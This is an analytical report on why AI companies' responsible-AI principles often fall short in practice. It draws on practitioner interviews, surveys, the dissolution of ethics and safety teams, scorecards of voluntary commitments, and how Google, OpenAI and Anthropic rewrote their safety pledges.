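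Responsible AI work is short of staff because senior managers allocate new posts to product and model development, and engineers who could run fairness tests spend their time on the main model. Early in the period, many companies had no staff for the work. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen of them worked on responsible AI alone, and eleven did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs.

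Volunteers sometimes investigated possible bias in models that were already on their way to release. In several cases the company set up a full-time team only after seeing their findings. The volunteers struggled to get credit for this work in performance reviews, and some risked their own promotions by doing it. A few interviewees described stress related to the work, and some had left their organisations by October 2020.

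Dedicated responsible AI staff still work to a launch date and budget set by the product team, and they check for bias or privacy problems in whatever time is left. In studies by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025), participants said this limited them to superficial tests when they could have done deeper ones. Fixing any problem they find may delay the launch, and practitioners in many studies reported that leaders resist responsible AI work that requires extra money or time.

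Incentives also work against responsible AI principles. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* draws on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and executives in technology, finance, health care and the public sector. One practitioner said, "We're rewarded for shipping the model." Another, who led responsible AI work, said product teams consulted them only after the product was built. At that stage, almost any serious objection causes a delay.

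Under these conditions, reviews can become box-ticking exercises, and practitioners told several research teams that they feared this was happening to their own procedures. A compliance officer in the MIT Sloan interviews described a checklist that engineers and compliance staff went through without independent verification. People fill in the form because it takes an hour, while the investigation it is supposed to record might take a month.

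Practitioners' lack of knowledge makes the problem worse, and lack of time isn't always the reason for it. Some try to remove bias by deleting the column that records a person's sex. If the makers of the hiring tool did this, the tool could still mark down applicants for career breaks, which are more common among women, and the makers would no longer have the data to notice. Others run every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding how the measures differ, and cite the results as proof that the model is fair. The hiring tool passed one fairness test and failed another, and a team that doesn't understand the difference between the tests can report the pass in good faith.

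Most of this matches the mechanisms that Frimpong inferred from public documents, particularly reviewers without the power to stop a launch and development cycles too short for a proper review. The interviews are better evidence that these mechanisms exist, because the interviewees have experienced them. They provide less evidence about whether competition is the cause. Start-ups appear to do worse than large technology companies, and their staff blame the pressure to survive. But start-ups also have less money and fewer people, so they might neglect responsible AI work even without competitors.

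### The same difficulty among committed people

Building AI to fight human trafficking is a useful comparison, because many of the people who do it work for charities, universities or the police and care a great deal about its purpose. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 of them between October 2025 and February 2026. Some worked for companies, so the sample isn't free of commercial pressure, but profit can't explain everything the participants reported.

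These people often had sincere ethical commitments, yet in their systems they addressed some concerns and narrowed, postponed or dropped others. Do-Ngoc and Carmel attribute this to professional background and institutional setting, which affect what a person recognises as an ethical problem. An investigator tends to look for evidence to support a prosecution, whereas someone who supports survivors is more likely to ask whether the system could expose them to harm.

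A choice of data can settle an ethical question without anyone discussing it as one. For example, some systems look for signs of trafficking in escort advertisements, but the same features appear in advertisements by people who do sex work by choice. A developer may treat the choice of features as a technical matter of accuracy, even though the police could visit someone the system wrongly flags.

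Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people work out what a principle requires while they are building the system. They therefore conclude that it is misleading to talk of a "gap" between principle and practice, which implies that people started with a clear principle and failed to carry it out. The argument is persuasive for vague principles such as fairness, but less so for specific commitments, since a company that promised an audit in January already knew what it had to do. Their findings also resemble ethical fading, except that the person may never have noticed the concern.

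### When objections succeed

Practitioners have learned to persuade their managers by pointing to legal risks, customer demand for responsible AI work, or damage to the company's reputation. To make their case, the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed would ask, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" ProPublica is an American investigative news organisation that in 2016 published a well-known analysis of racial bias in software used by criminal courts.

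Law appears to be an especially effective argument, and it can work even before it takes effect. Several studies found companies writing internal policies and creating roles because they expected regulation. In terms of the two-company game, managers were responding to a penalty they expected. Practitioners report more mixed results from arguments about long-term profit. Many use them, but say they tend to produce superficial compliance, because the company stops when it has done enough to look good.

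Some companies have also given something up to act responsibly. A legal adviser told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East about several pilot projects that stalled over possible misuse even though the technology worked. A European telecommunications firm created an award for teams that made difficult ethical decisions, such as shelving a promising model because it was unfair. At a European insurer, the risk team estimated what it would cost if the press exposed a biased algorithm, and an executive said that the conversation changed after that. The article doesn't name these companies or indicate how often such cases occur, but they show that reviewers can sometimes prevail in ordinary commercial firms.

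### Why surveys sound more cheerful

Surveys reach more people than interviews and often give a more favourable picture. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024 for *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (2025). They recruited 276 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and 138 through online forums and social media. Of the total, 307 had experience of developing AI.

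About 68% of those with development experience said that they "always" or "often" considered ethical principles in their work, and only 12% answered "rarely" or "never". Among managers, 57% rated their company's integration of the principles as moderately or extremely effective. These answers can be reconciled with the more than 120 papers on the low priority given to such principles, because a developer can consider fairness every day without ever having time to test for it, and the managers were assessing their own work.

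Answers were less impressive when the questions were more specific. Only 31 of 60 managers said their company regularly audited its AI systems for compliance with ethical principles. About 65% of the developers who answered a question about risk and impact assessments said their company carried them out, but when asked to describe these assessments, one cited the security team's routine checks and another wrote only "Peer reviews". An AI researcher said of the ethics statements that many academic venues expect, "Honestly I lie and alway repeat the same 2 sentences."

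In the survey, a person's role explained about 3% of the variation in how familiar people were with ethical principles, but about 16% of the variation in how often they considered those principles. Baldwin and colleagues infer that the norms of a job affect behaviour more than individual knowledge does. If so, changing what a job requires will achieve more than a course on AI ethics, though a single survey can't establish this.

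Companies that use AI without building it seem to have a similar problem and less information about it. The Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, and the training company Acteon interviewed senior leaders about how their staff use generative AI. Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don't Always Change Behaviour* (2026) summarises the results without giving the number of interviews. Many leaders said their organisations put little emphasis on training people to think critically about AI output. Some felt that adopting AI mattered more to their organisation than using it responsibly, and some had no clear way to check what employees were doing with it.

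Three tensions came up in the interviews: between enabling staff and controlling them, between approving a technology and holding people accountable for its use, and between efficiency and workplace culture. The researchers think a company has to keep balancing these rather than resolve them once. That may be right, but balancing them is difficult if staff don't know the rules. The Institute of Business Ethics' *An Ethical Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports on a separate survey of more than 12,000 working adults in 16 countries, in which only 30% knew of any AI ethics guidelines where they worked, while 71% knew of general standards of ethical conduct.

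### Who takes part in the studies

People who agree to an interview about responsible AI usually care about it. Rakova and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and asked them to suggest others, which tends to produce a group who know and agree with one another. Participants have reason to overstate the neglect of their work, since most specialists would like a larger budget, but also to understate it, because their employer might recognise them. Only 11 of the 26 interviews were recorded, and several participants asked to check the written notes to make sure nobody could identify them.

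The people who turn down budget requests appear much less often in the interviews. Deng and colleagues note that the research concentrates on engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers, and call for more studies of executives, product managers and lawyers. A product manager might say that reviewers raised a minor issue two days before launch, but the interviews would rarely include that account.

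The studies also lean heavily towards the West, although the review gives inconsistent figures. In one place it lists 130 of the 161 papers as including participants from the United States, and in another it gives the American share as 38%. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Several of the studies of Asian practitioners found more enthusiasm for technical progress and less concern about responsible AI, but nine papers are too few to support generalisations about the whole continent.

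About a fifth of the papers had authors who worked in industry. Five of the review's nine authors are at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Rakova and colleagues worked for Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that technology companies helped to found. Such ties make it easier to recruit practitioners, who are otherwise hard to reach, but could also discourage awkward questions about an employer. The conclusions are unflattering to the industry, so any such bias would more likely have affected which questions the researchers asked than what they reported.

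The biggest gap in the evidence is on the companies that build the most capable models. Most of the 161 studies deal with older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict or classify, and Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the organisations researchers still need to study. Outsiders know about staff at these companies largely through people who left, leaked information or signed a public letter.

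### What happened to four teams

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI research team until December 2020. She had written a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked Google to explain the decision and said she would agree a date to leave if it would not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says it fired her.

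Google said the paper fell short of its standards. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, wrote that the authors had submitted it a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google also dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. It kept the team and put it under new management. Because the dispute concerned a publication rather than a product launch, it is better evidence of how free employees are to criticise a technology their employer relies on than of skipped safety checks.

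Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles. It had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had dismissed the remaining members as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. Microsoft replied that it still had its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the internal rules, and that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in product teams.

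Platformer had also obtained a recording of a meeting about the 2022 reorganisation. In it, a vice-president, John Montgomery, told the team that senior executives were putting "very, very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. This is unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure, because a manager was explaining the reorganisation to the people it affected and didn't expect the public to hear him. But it is evidence only about the reorganisation, and the final dismissals may have had more to do with the wider job cuts.

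Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as the news site The Information first reported. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of its main products and that they would continue to work on responsible AI across the company. Practitioners often complain that product teams consult them too late, and a reviewer who sits with the developers can raise a problem early. But a reviewer who reports to the head of a product works for someone who has to meet a launch date.

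In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power.

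OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. That summer, when US senators asked about the promise, OpenAI described it as a commitment to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety across the whole company. That commitment is easier to fulfil than the original, because "safety" can include routine product testing that OpenAI would have done anyway.

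It is hard to tell whether OpenAI broke the promise. The four years from July 2023 had barely begun when the team closed, and the announcement didn't say how much computing power the team would get in any one year. The promise specified a percentage and a period, but nobody outside the company could check it because OpenAI gave no figures from which to work out the team's share. OpenAI at least revised the promise when it changed the wording, and the refused requests, if Fortune's sources are right, suggest that the original promise had little influence on who got the computing power.

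### Staff letters and the cost of speaking

The departures at OpenAI also revealed why former employees had said so little. Vox reported in May 2024 that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. For many, the shares were worth more than everything else they owned, so their silence had been weak evidence that they had no complaints. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have existed, and the company released former staff from it.

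In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline.

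Two years later, in July 2026, a much larger group of more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Appealing to a government, and not just to their own managers, makes sense if they thought their employers were in something like the two-company game, where neither company gains by holding back alone.

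## Public promises scored against public disclosures

Researchers rarely get to interview staff at the companies that build the most capable models, but anyone can compare what those companies publish with what they promised. Scorecards do this systematically, and they don't depend on who agrees to be interviewed. However, most measure whether a company has published evidence of a practice, not whether it follows the practice.

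### How to turn a commitment into a score

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect their model weights, and reward outsiders who report faults. They also promised to make AI-generated sound and images recognisable, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study the risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

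*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. The researchers searched what the 16 companies had published about themselves up to 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and news reports. A company got 1 point for an indicator if its publications were enough to show that it had satisfied it, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

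For example, one commitment covers model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues divided this commitment into three indicators and scored Anthropic as follows.

| What the commitment asks for | What Anthropic had published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights in a secure environment | It was introducing security measures for the weights, including controls that need two people | 1 |
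| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | Its safety framework indicated that it had an insider-risk programme | 1 |
| Give access only to staff whose jobs require it | The framework described tools for managing access, but didn't specifically say that access to the weights was restricted | 0 |

Anthropic therefore scored 2 out of 3, or 67%. The 0 probably reflects a lack of disclosure, since it would be surprising if Anthropic let every employee copy its weights. The point for the insider-risk programme, on the other hand, may overstate Anthropic's safeguards, because Wang and colleagues could see that Anthropic referred to a programme but not whether it would work.

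A company's overall score is its points divided by 30, so commitments with more indicators count for more. Public reporting has seven indicators, while rewards for reporting faults have two. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average score would fall to just under half.

### What the 16 companies scored

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average score was 52% in the final version of the paper by Wang and colleagues. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had at least 15 months.

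The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with the safety of the most capable models. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Membership itself could earn a company up to two of the 30 points, for sharing information, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored 0. This is less alarming than it looks because some of the eleven mostly don't develop models, Meta had published the weights of its main models, and companies have a good reason to keep quiet about their security. The average is also sensitive to single scoring decisions. Palantir has full marks in one of the paper's tables but 0 in the text, and full marks would raise the average to 23%.

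The highest average, 92% for making AI-generated content recognisable, is misleading because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and automatically got full marks.

Only Google and Inflection got the point for "empowering" their trust and safety teams, which required a company to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. This result supports what practitioners say in interviews. No company got the point for helping citizens to understand the technology.

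The two scorers initially disagreed in 117 of the 480 cases, or about a quarter. Two people answering at random would disagree in about half, so the scoring was much better than guesswork but still needed a lot of judgement. A difference of one or two points between companies therefore means little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large to explain by disagreement between scorers.

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, so a score of 0 on any of the others is weak evidence of a breach. A 0 on public reporting is stronger evidence, because the company promised to publish a report. The average score on this commitment was 64%, and Anthropic was the only company to satisfy all seven indicators.

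### Companies that mostly use AI

Most organisations with an AI policy don't build advanced models. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, from banks to mining firms. A language model filled in a questionnaire about each company from its public reports and policies, answering only where the evidence was explicit. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample. Companies could correct or add to their entries, though the foundation thanks only 14 for actively sharing their practices. The sample favours large companies, which tend to publish more.

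| What companies report publicly | Share of all companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Following a named AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Human rights impact assessments of AI | 7% |
| A formal register of their AI models | 2.7% |

Among the companies with a strategy, 76% show no evidence of a policy for checking the quality of AI training data. Such a policy might require the maker of the hiring tool to check past hiring decisions for bias before training a model on them.

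Companies report the practical measures much less often than the strategies. Decoupling would produce this pattern, but so would the way companies normally decide what to disclose. A company describes its strategy and board committees in the annual report because investors ask about them. If it keeps a register of models, it has less reason to tell the public.

The UN Innovation Network's launch notice, *Responsible AI in practice*, puts the share of companies that name a framework at "one in ten", and Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* puts it at 10%. The full report gives 13%, which is the better figure because 10% is probably a loose rounding of it. The report also gives 28.7% in one place, which can't be right for the whole sample because almost every sector falls below it.

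Just over half of the companies that name a framework cite the EU's AI Act. The Act is a law, so some of them are committing to what they are already required to do. Nearly half of those citing it are based outside the EU, but the Act also applies to many foreign companies that sell there.

Companies also report few measures to help workers affected by AI. About 31% report training or reskilling for staff who have to adapt to AI, but only 12% describe structured training across the organisation. While 14% report a policy to reduce the harm that AI might do to workers, many of these policies are too general to check. Only 2.3% report a way for employees to complain about AI. Employees might be able to use a general whistleblowing channel, but they are unlikely to do so if they don't know that software gave them a low rating.

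The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reports that 77 of 200 large technology companies had published AI principles, and 24 explained how they governed AI internally. None showed proof of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of its AI systems. This doesn't contradict the 7% in the larger study, where companies only had to report that they carried out assessments, because the alliance wanted to see what each assessment covered, whom the system could affect and what the company found. Microsoft came closest, having commissioned an assessment of technology it licenses to law enforcement agencies.

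### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026 edition) relies more on expert judgement. It grades nine AI developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected company documents, safety test results, news reports and answers to a survey, which five of the nine companies completed. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best from A to F, giving each indicator whatever weight they thought it deserved. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

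| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F |

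"Existential safety" means preparing for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities and escape human control. It counts as much as current harms in the overall grades, so someone who gave that danger more or less weight could grade the companies differently. The panel also marked down several leading companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause development.

The institute campaigns on AI risk. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the organisation that publishes the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even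 as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns. The institute keeps panel members' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether they agreed with each other.

These are reasons to treat the exact grades with caution, but the ranking is probably more reliable. Wang and colleagues used a different method and also placed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top. The two results aren't fully independent, though, because both rely heavily on what the companies publish.

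Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It told Axios that its business customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

The objection is partly valid. A developer can't monitor copies that run on other people's computers, and one of the indicators covers protection against users removing safeguards, which the developer of an open-weight model can't easily prevent. But a company that releases open-weight models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and both scored higher than Mistral. Testing before release arguably matters more for an open-weight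 model, because the developer can't recall it.

### Grades for transparency alone

A scorecard that aims to measure only disclosure avoids some of these problems, because a low score is correct for a company that publishes little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from a team led by Stanford University researchers, gives companies up to 100 points for what they reveal about their main models, including training data, risks and economic effects.

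The 13 companies scored in 2025 averaged about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Part of the drop in the average comes from a change in the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy. They also scored some companies for the first time, so the difference between the 2024 and 2025 averages doesn't measure how much less the same companies disclosed.

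Companies that wrote their own transparency reports and worked with the researchers to update them scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into the index. IBM came first with 95 points, though Wang and colleagues had given it only 53%, while OpenAI, which they had scored highest, came in the middle. A company can document its models thoroughly and still publish little about the specific commitments it made to the White House.

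### A late report: Gemini 2.5 Pro

None of these scorecards is good at detecting promises kept late. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. Under the White House commitments, Google had promised to publish a report, including safety test results, on every significant new model it released to the public. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it had also promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models before deploying them, to be open about how it did this, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played.

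Google called the release "experimental". In early April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google had already tested the model and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. But within days of the release Google had opened the model to all users of its free app, saying it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one on 28 April.

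That August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories argued that calling a publicly available model experimental didn't remove Google's obligations, and asked it to define "deployment" as the point when the public can use a model. Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It also said it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release.

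Google can argue that it kept the letter of its promises, because neither set of commitments says how soon a report must appear, and the Seoul text leaves companies considerable freedom over how they involve outside testers. Calling the model "experimental" is a poor defence, since a model in a free app used by millions of people has been released to the public on any ordinary reading. People also need to know about a model's risks when they start using it, and for the first three weeks they had no card to read. A deadline such as "on the day of release" would have made clear whether Google was late.

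A yearly scorecard would not show this episode. If Wang and colleagues had scored Google again at the end of 2025, they would have found a detailed model card and could have awarded the same points as if Google had published it on the first day.

### From "not disclosed" to "not done"

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO warn against the common mistake of treating missing evidence as evidence that a company did nothing. Their report says that 72% of companies "do not report" any impact assessment of AI. But when the foundation's own director of responsible business summarised the data in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* (Fowler, 2026), the summary said that 72% "conduct no" such assessments.

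Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 companies promise to test their AI for bias, and 50 of them do. Of those 50, 30 publish evidence and 20 don't. Of the 50 that don't test, 5 publish a policy that nobody follows, and 45 publish nothing.

| | Publish evidence (score 1) | Publish nothing (score 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Test for bias** | 30 | 20 |
| **Don't test** | 5 | 45 |

The scorecard credits 35 companies, but 50 keep their promise to test. Of the 65 that score 0, 20 do the tests, so reading a 0 as "not done" is wrong for nearly a third of them. The scorecard could also overstate how many companies keep their promise, since it would credit 60 if 30 of the companies that don't test published an impressive policy.

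How strongly a company's silence suggests inaction depends on why it might be silent. A company might not describe how it secures model weights because the details could help a thief, so silence there is weak evidence. Silence about rewards for reporting faults is much stronger evidence, because a reward can't attract people who haven't heard of it. Wang and colleagues found an average score of 34% for the reward commitment, with eight companies at 0. These results are better evidence of inaction than the lower score for securing weights.

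A lack of disclosure is most informative when a company promised to publish something. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, both signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish a safety framework by a summit in Paris in February 2025. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from either company.

The opposite error is to credit a company with a practice because a document describes it, and it is harder to notice because the company has no reason to correct it. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations. They noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but their rule was to reward steps in the right direction and disregard contrary conduct. The Future of Life Institute considers a wider range of evidence but still has to assume that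 companies' official reports are true.

Even a real policy may not reach the people meant to follow it. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) reports that, in an earlier analysis of 1,000 companies, 76% of those with an AI strategy had managers overseeing it, but only 41% let employees see the company's AI policies or required them to confirm that they had read them. Announcements carry a similar risk. A scorer in July 2023 could have credited OpenAI for its promise to the Superalignment team, but could not have known how the company would respond to the team's requests for computing power.

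## How companies rewrote their promises, and which they kept

When a company rewrites a promise, anyone can compare the two dated versions, whereas scorecards can only estimate what companies do in private. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each weakened a promise that limited what they could build or release, and each cited competitors as part of the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have also held back somewhat to their own disadvantage, in one case against the wishes of the US government.

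### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google made its 2018 pledge after the staff protests over its drone contract with the Pentagon, known as Project Maven. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), a notice from an American privacy group, Google also chose not to renew the contract. In the original text, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

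- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technology whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google added that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It described its principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

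The pledge had gaps from the start, and the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) called it vague on the day it appeared. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of software for spotting vehicles in drone footage was image recognition, whatever the Pentagon did with the results. But a contract to guide missiles would plainly have broken the pledge.

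On 4 February 2025 Google removed all four exclusions. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the technology in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025, compares the two versions). The old text also referred to international law, but used it to rule out certain projects. Google can now take on a weapons project if it judges the oversight appropriate.

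Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post. They cited a "global competition" for leadership in AI (Fortune, 2025) and said democracies should lead its development (a second Fortune report, 2025). They also argued that the technology had changed since 2018 (TRT World, *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare*, 2025). That is a good reason to update the principles, since a general-purpose model can have military uses its makers never planned, but Google could have dealt with that by narrowing its weapons ban.

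EPIC objected that vague language had replaced a clear limit. Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people.

Five months later, in July 2025, the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic still barred some military uses, so a company didn't yet have to drop such bans to win a contract.

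### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Under the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. These limits did not depend on what competitors did.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that a careless rival raises the danger to everyone, which limits how much good OpenAI's own safeguards can do.

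Much depends on OpenAI's own estimate of the harm that weakening its safeguards would do. As an invented example, suppose its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse its model and a rival's stop 80%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 81% and still have stronger safeguards than the rival. Of 1,000 attempts to misuse OpenAI's model, 190 would then succeed instead of 10. The change would do little harm if most of those people would otherwise have used the rival's model, but a lot if OpenAI's model is more capable or easier to get.

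The conditions make the clause better than quietly lowering standards, because OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment and a secret one would be a breach. But if every company adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lead the others to lower their standards to just above its own. Anthropic had rejected this kind of reasoning two years earlier, stating in a footnote to its first safety framework that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did (Anthropic, 2023).

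### Anthropic's promise to pause

That framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined AI Safety Levels, which require stricter precautions as models become more dangerous. Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the precautions for the next level. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government that year, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

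The 2023 promise already allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A revision in October 2024 also allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its general promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

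| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | Pause development or delay release | Delay only in two situations, which depend on competitors |
| If competitors' models are dangerous | No excuse for Anthropic's | May help to justify going ahead, with an explanation and the board's approval |
| Regular public reporting | A model card for each significant new model | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

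Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for having contained the catastrophic risk. The promise therefore doesn't apply if even one careless competitor is close behind.

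Other parts of the new policy are stricter. Anthropic must give most of its staff the unredacted Risk Reports, and it may not use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. If a report on a highly capable model has significant redactions, an outside reviewer without financial ties to Anthropic must see an almost complete version and publish an assessment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that Anthropic could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

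### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who helped the non-profit AI evaluator METR devise policies of this kind in 2023 and led the rewriting at Anthropic, makes the fullest case for the change. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a personal stake in the company. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) is more candid than the official announcement and accepts Anthropic's responsibility for leading people to think the promise was binding.

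He says the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks, and that getting one company to stop was never a main aim. METR's original proposal allowed a company to carry on if others raced ahead, provided it said openly that this was dangerous.

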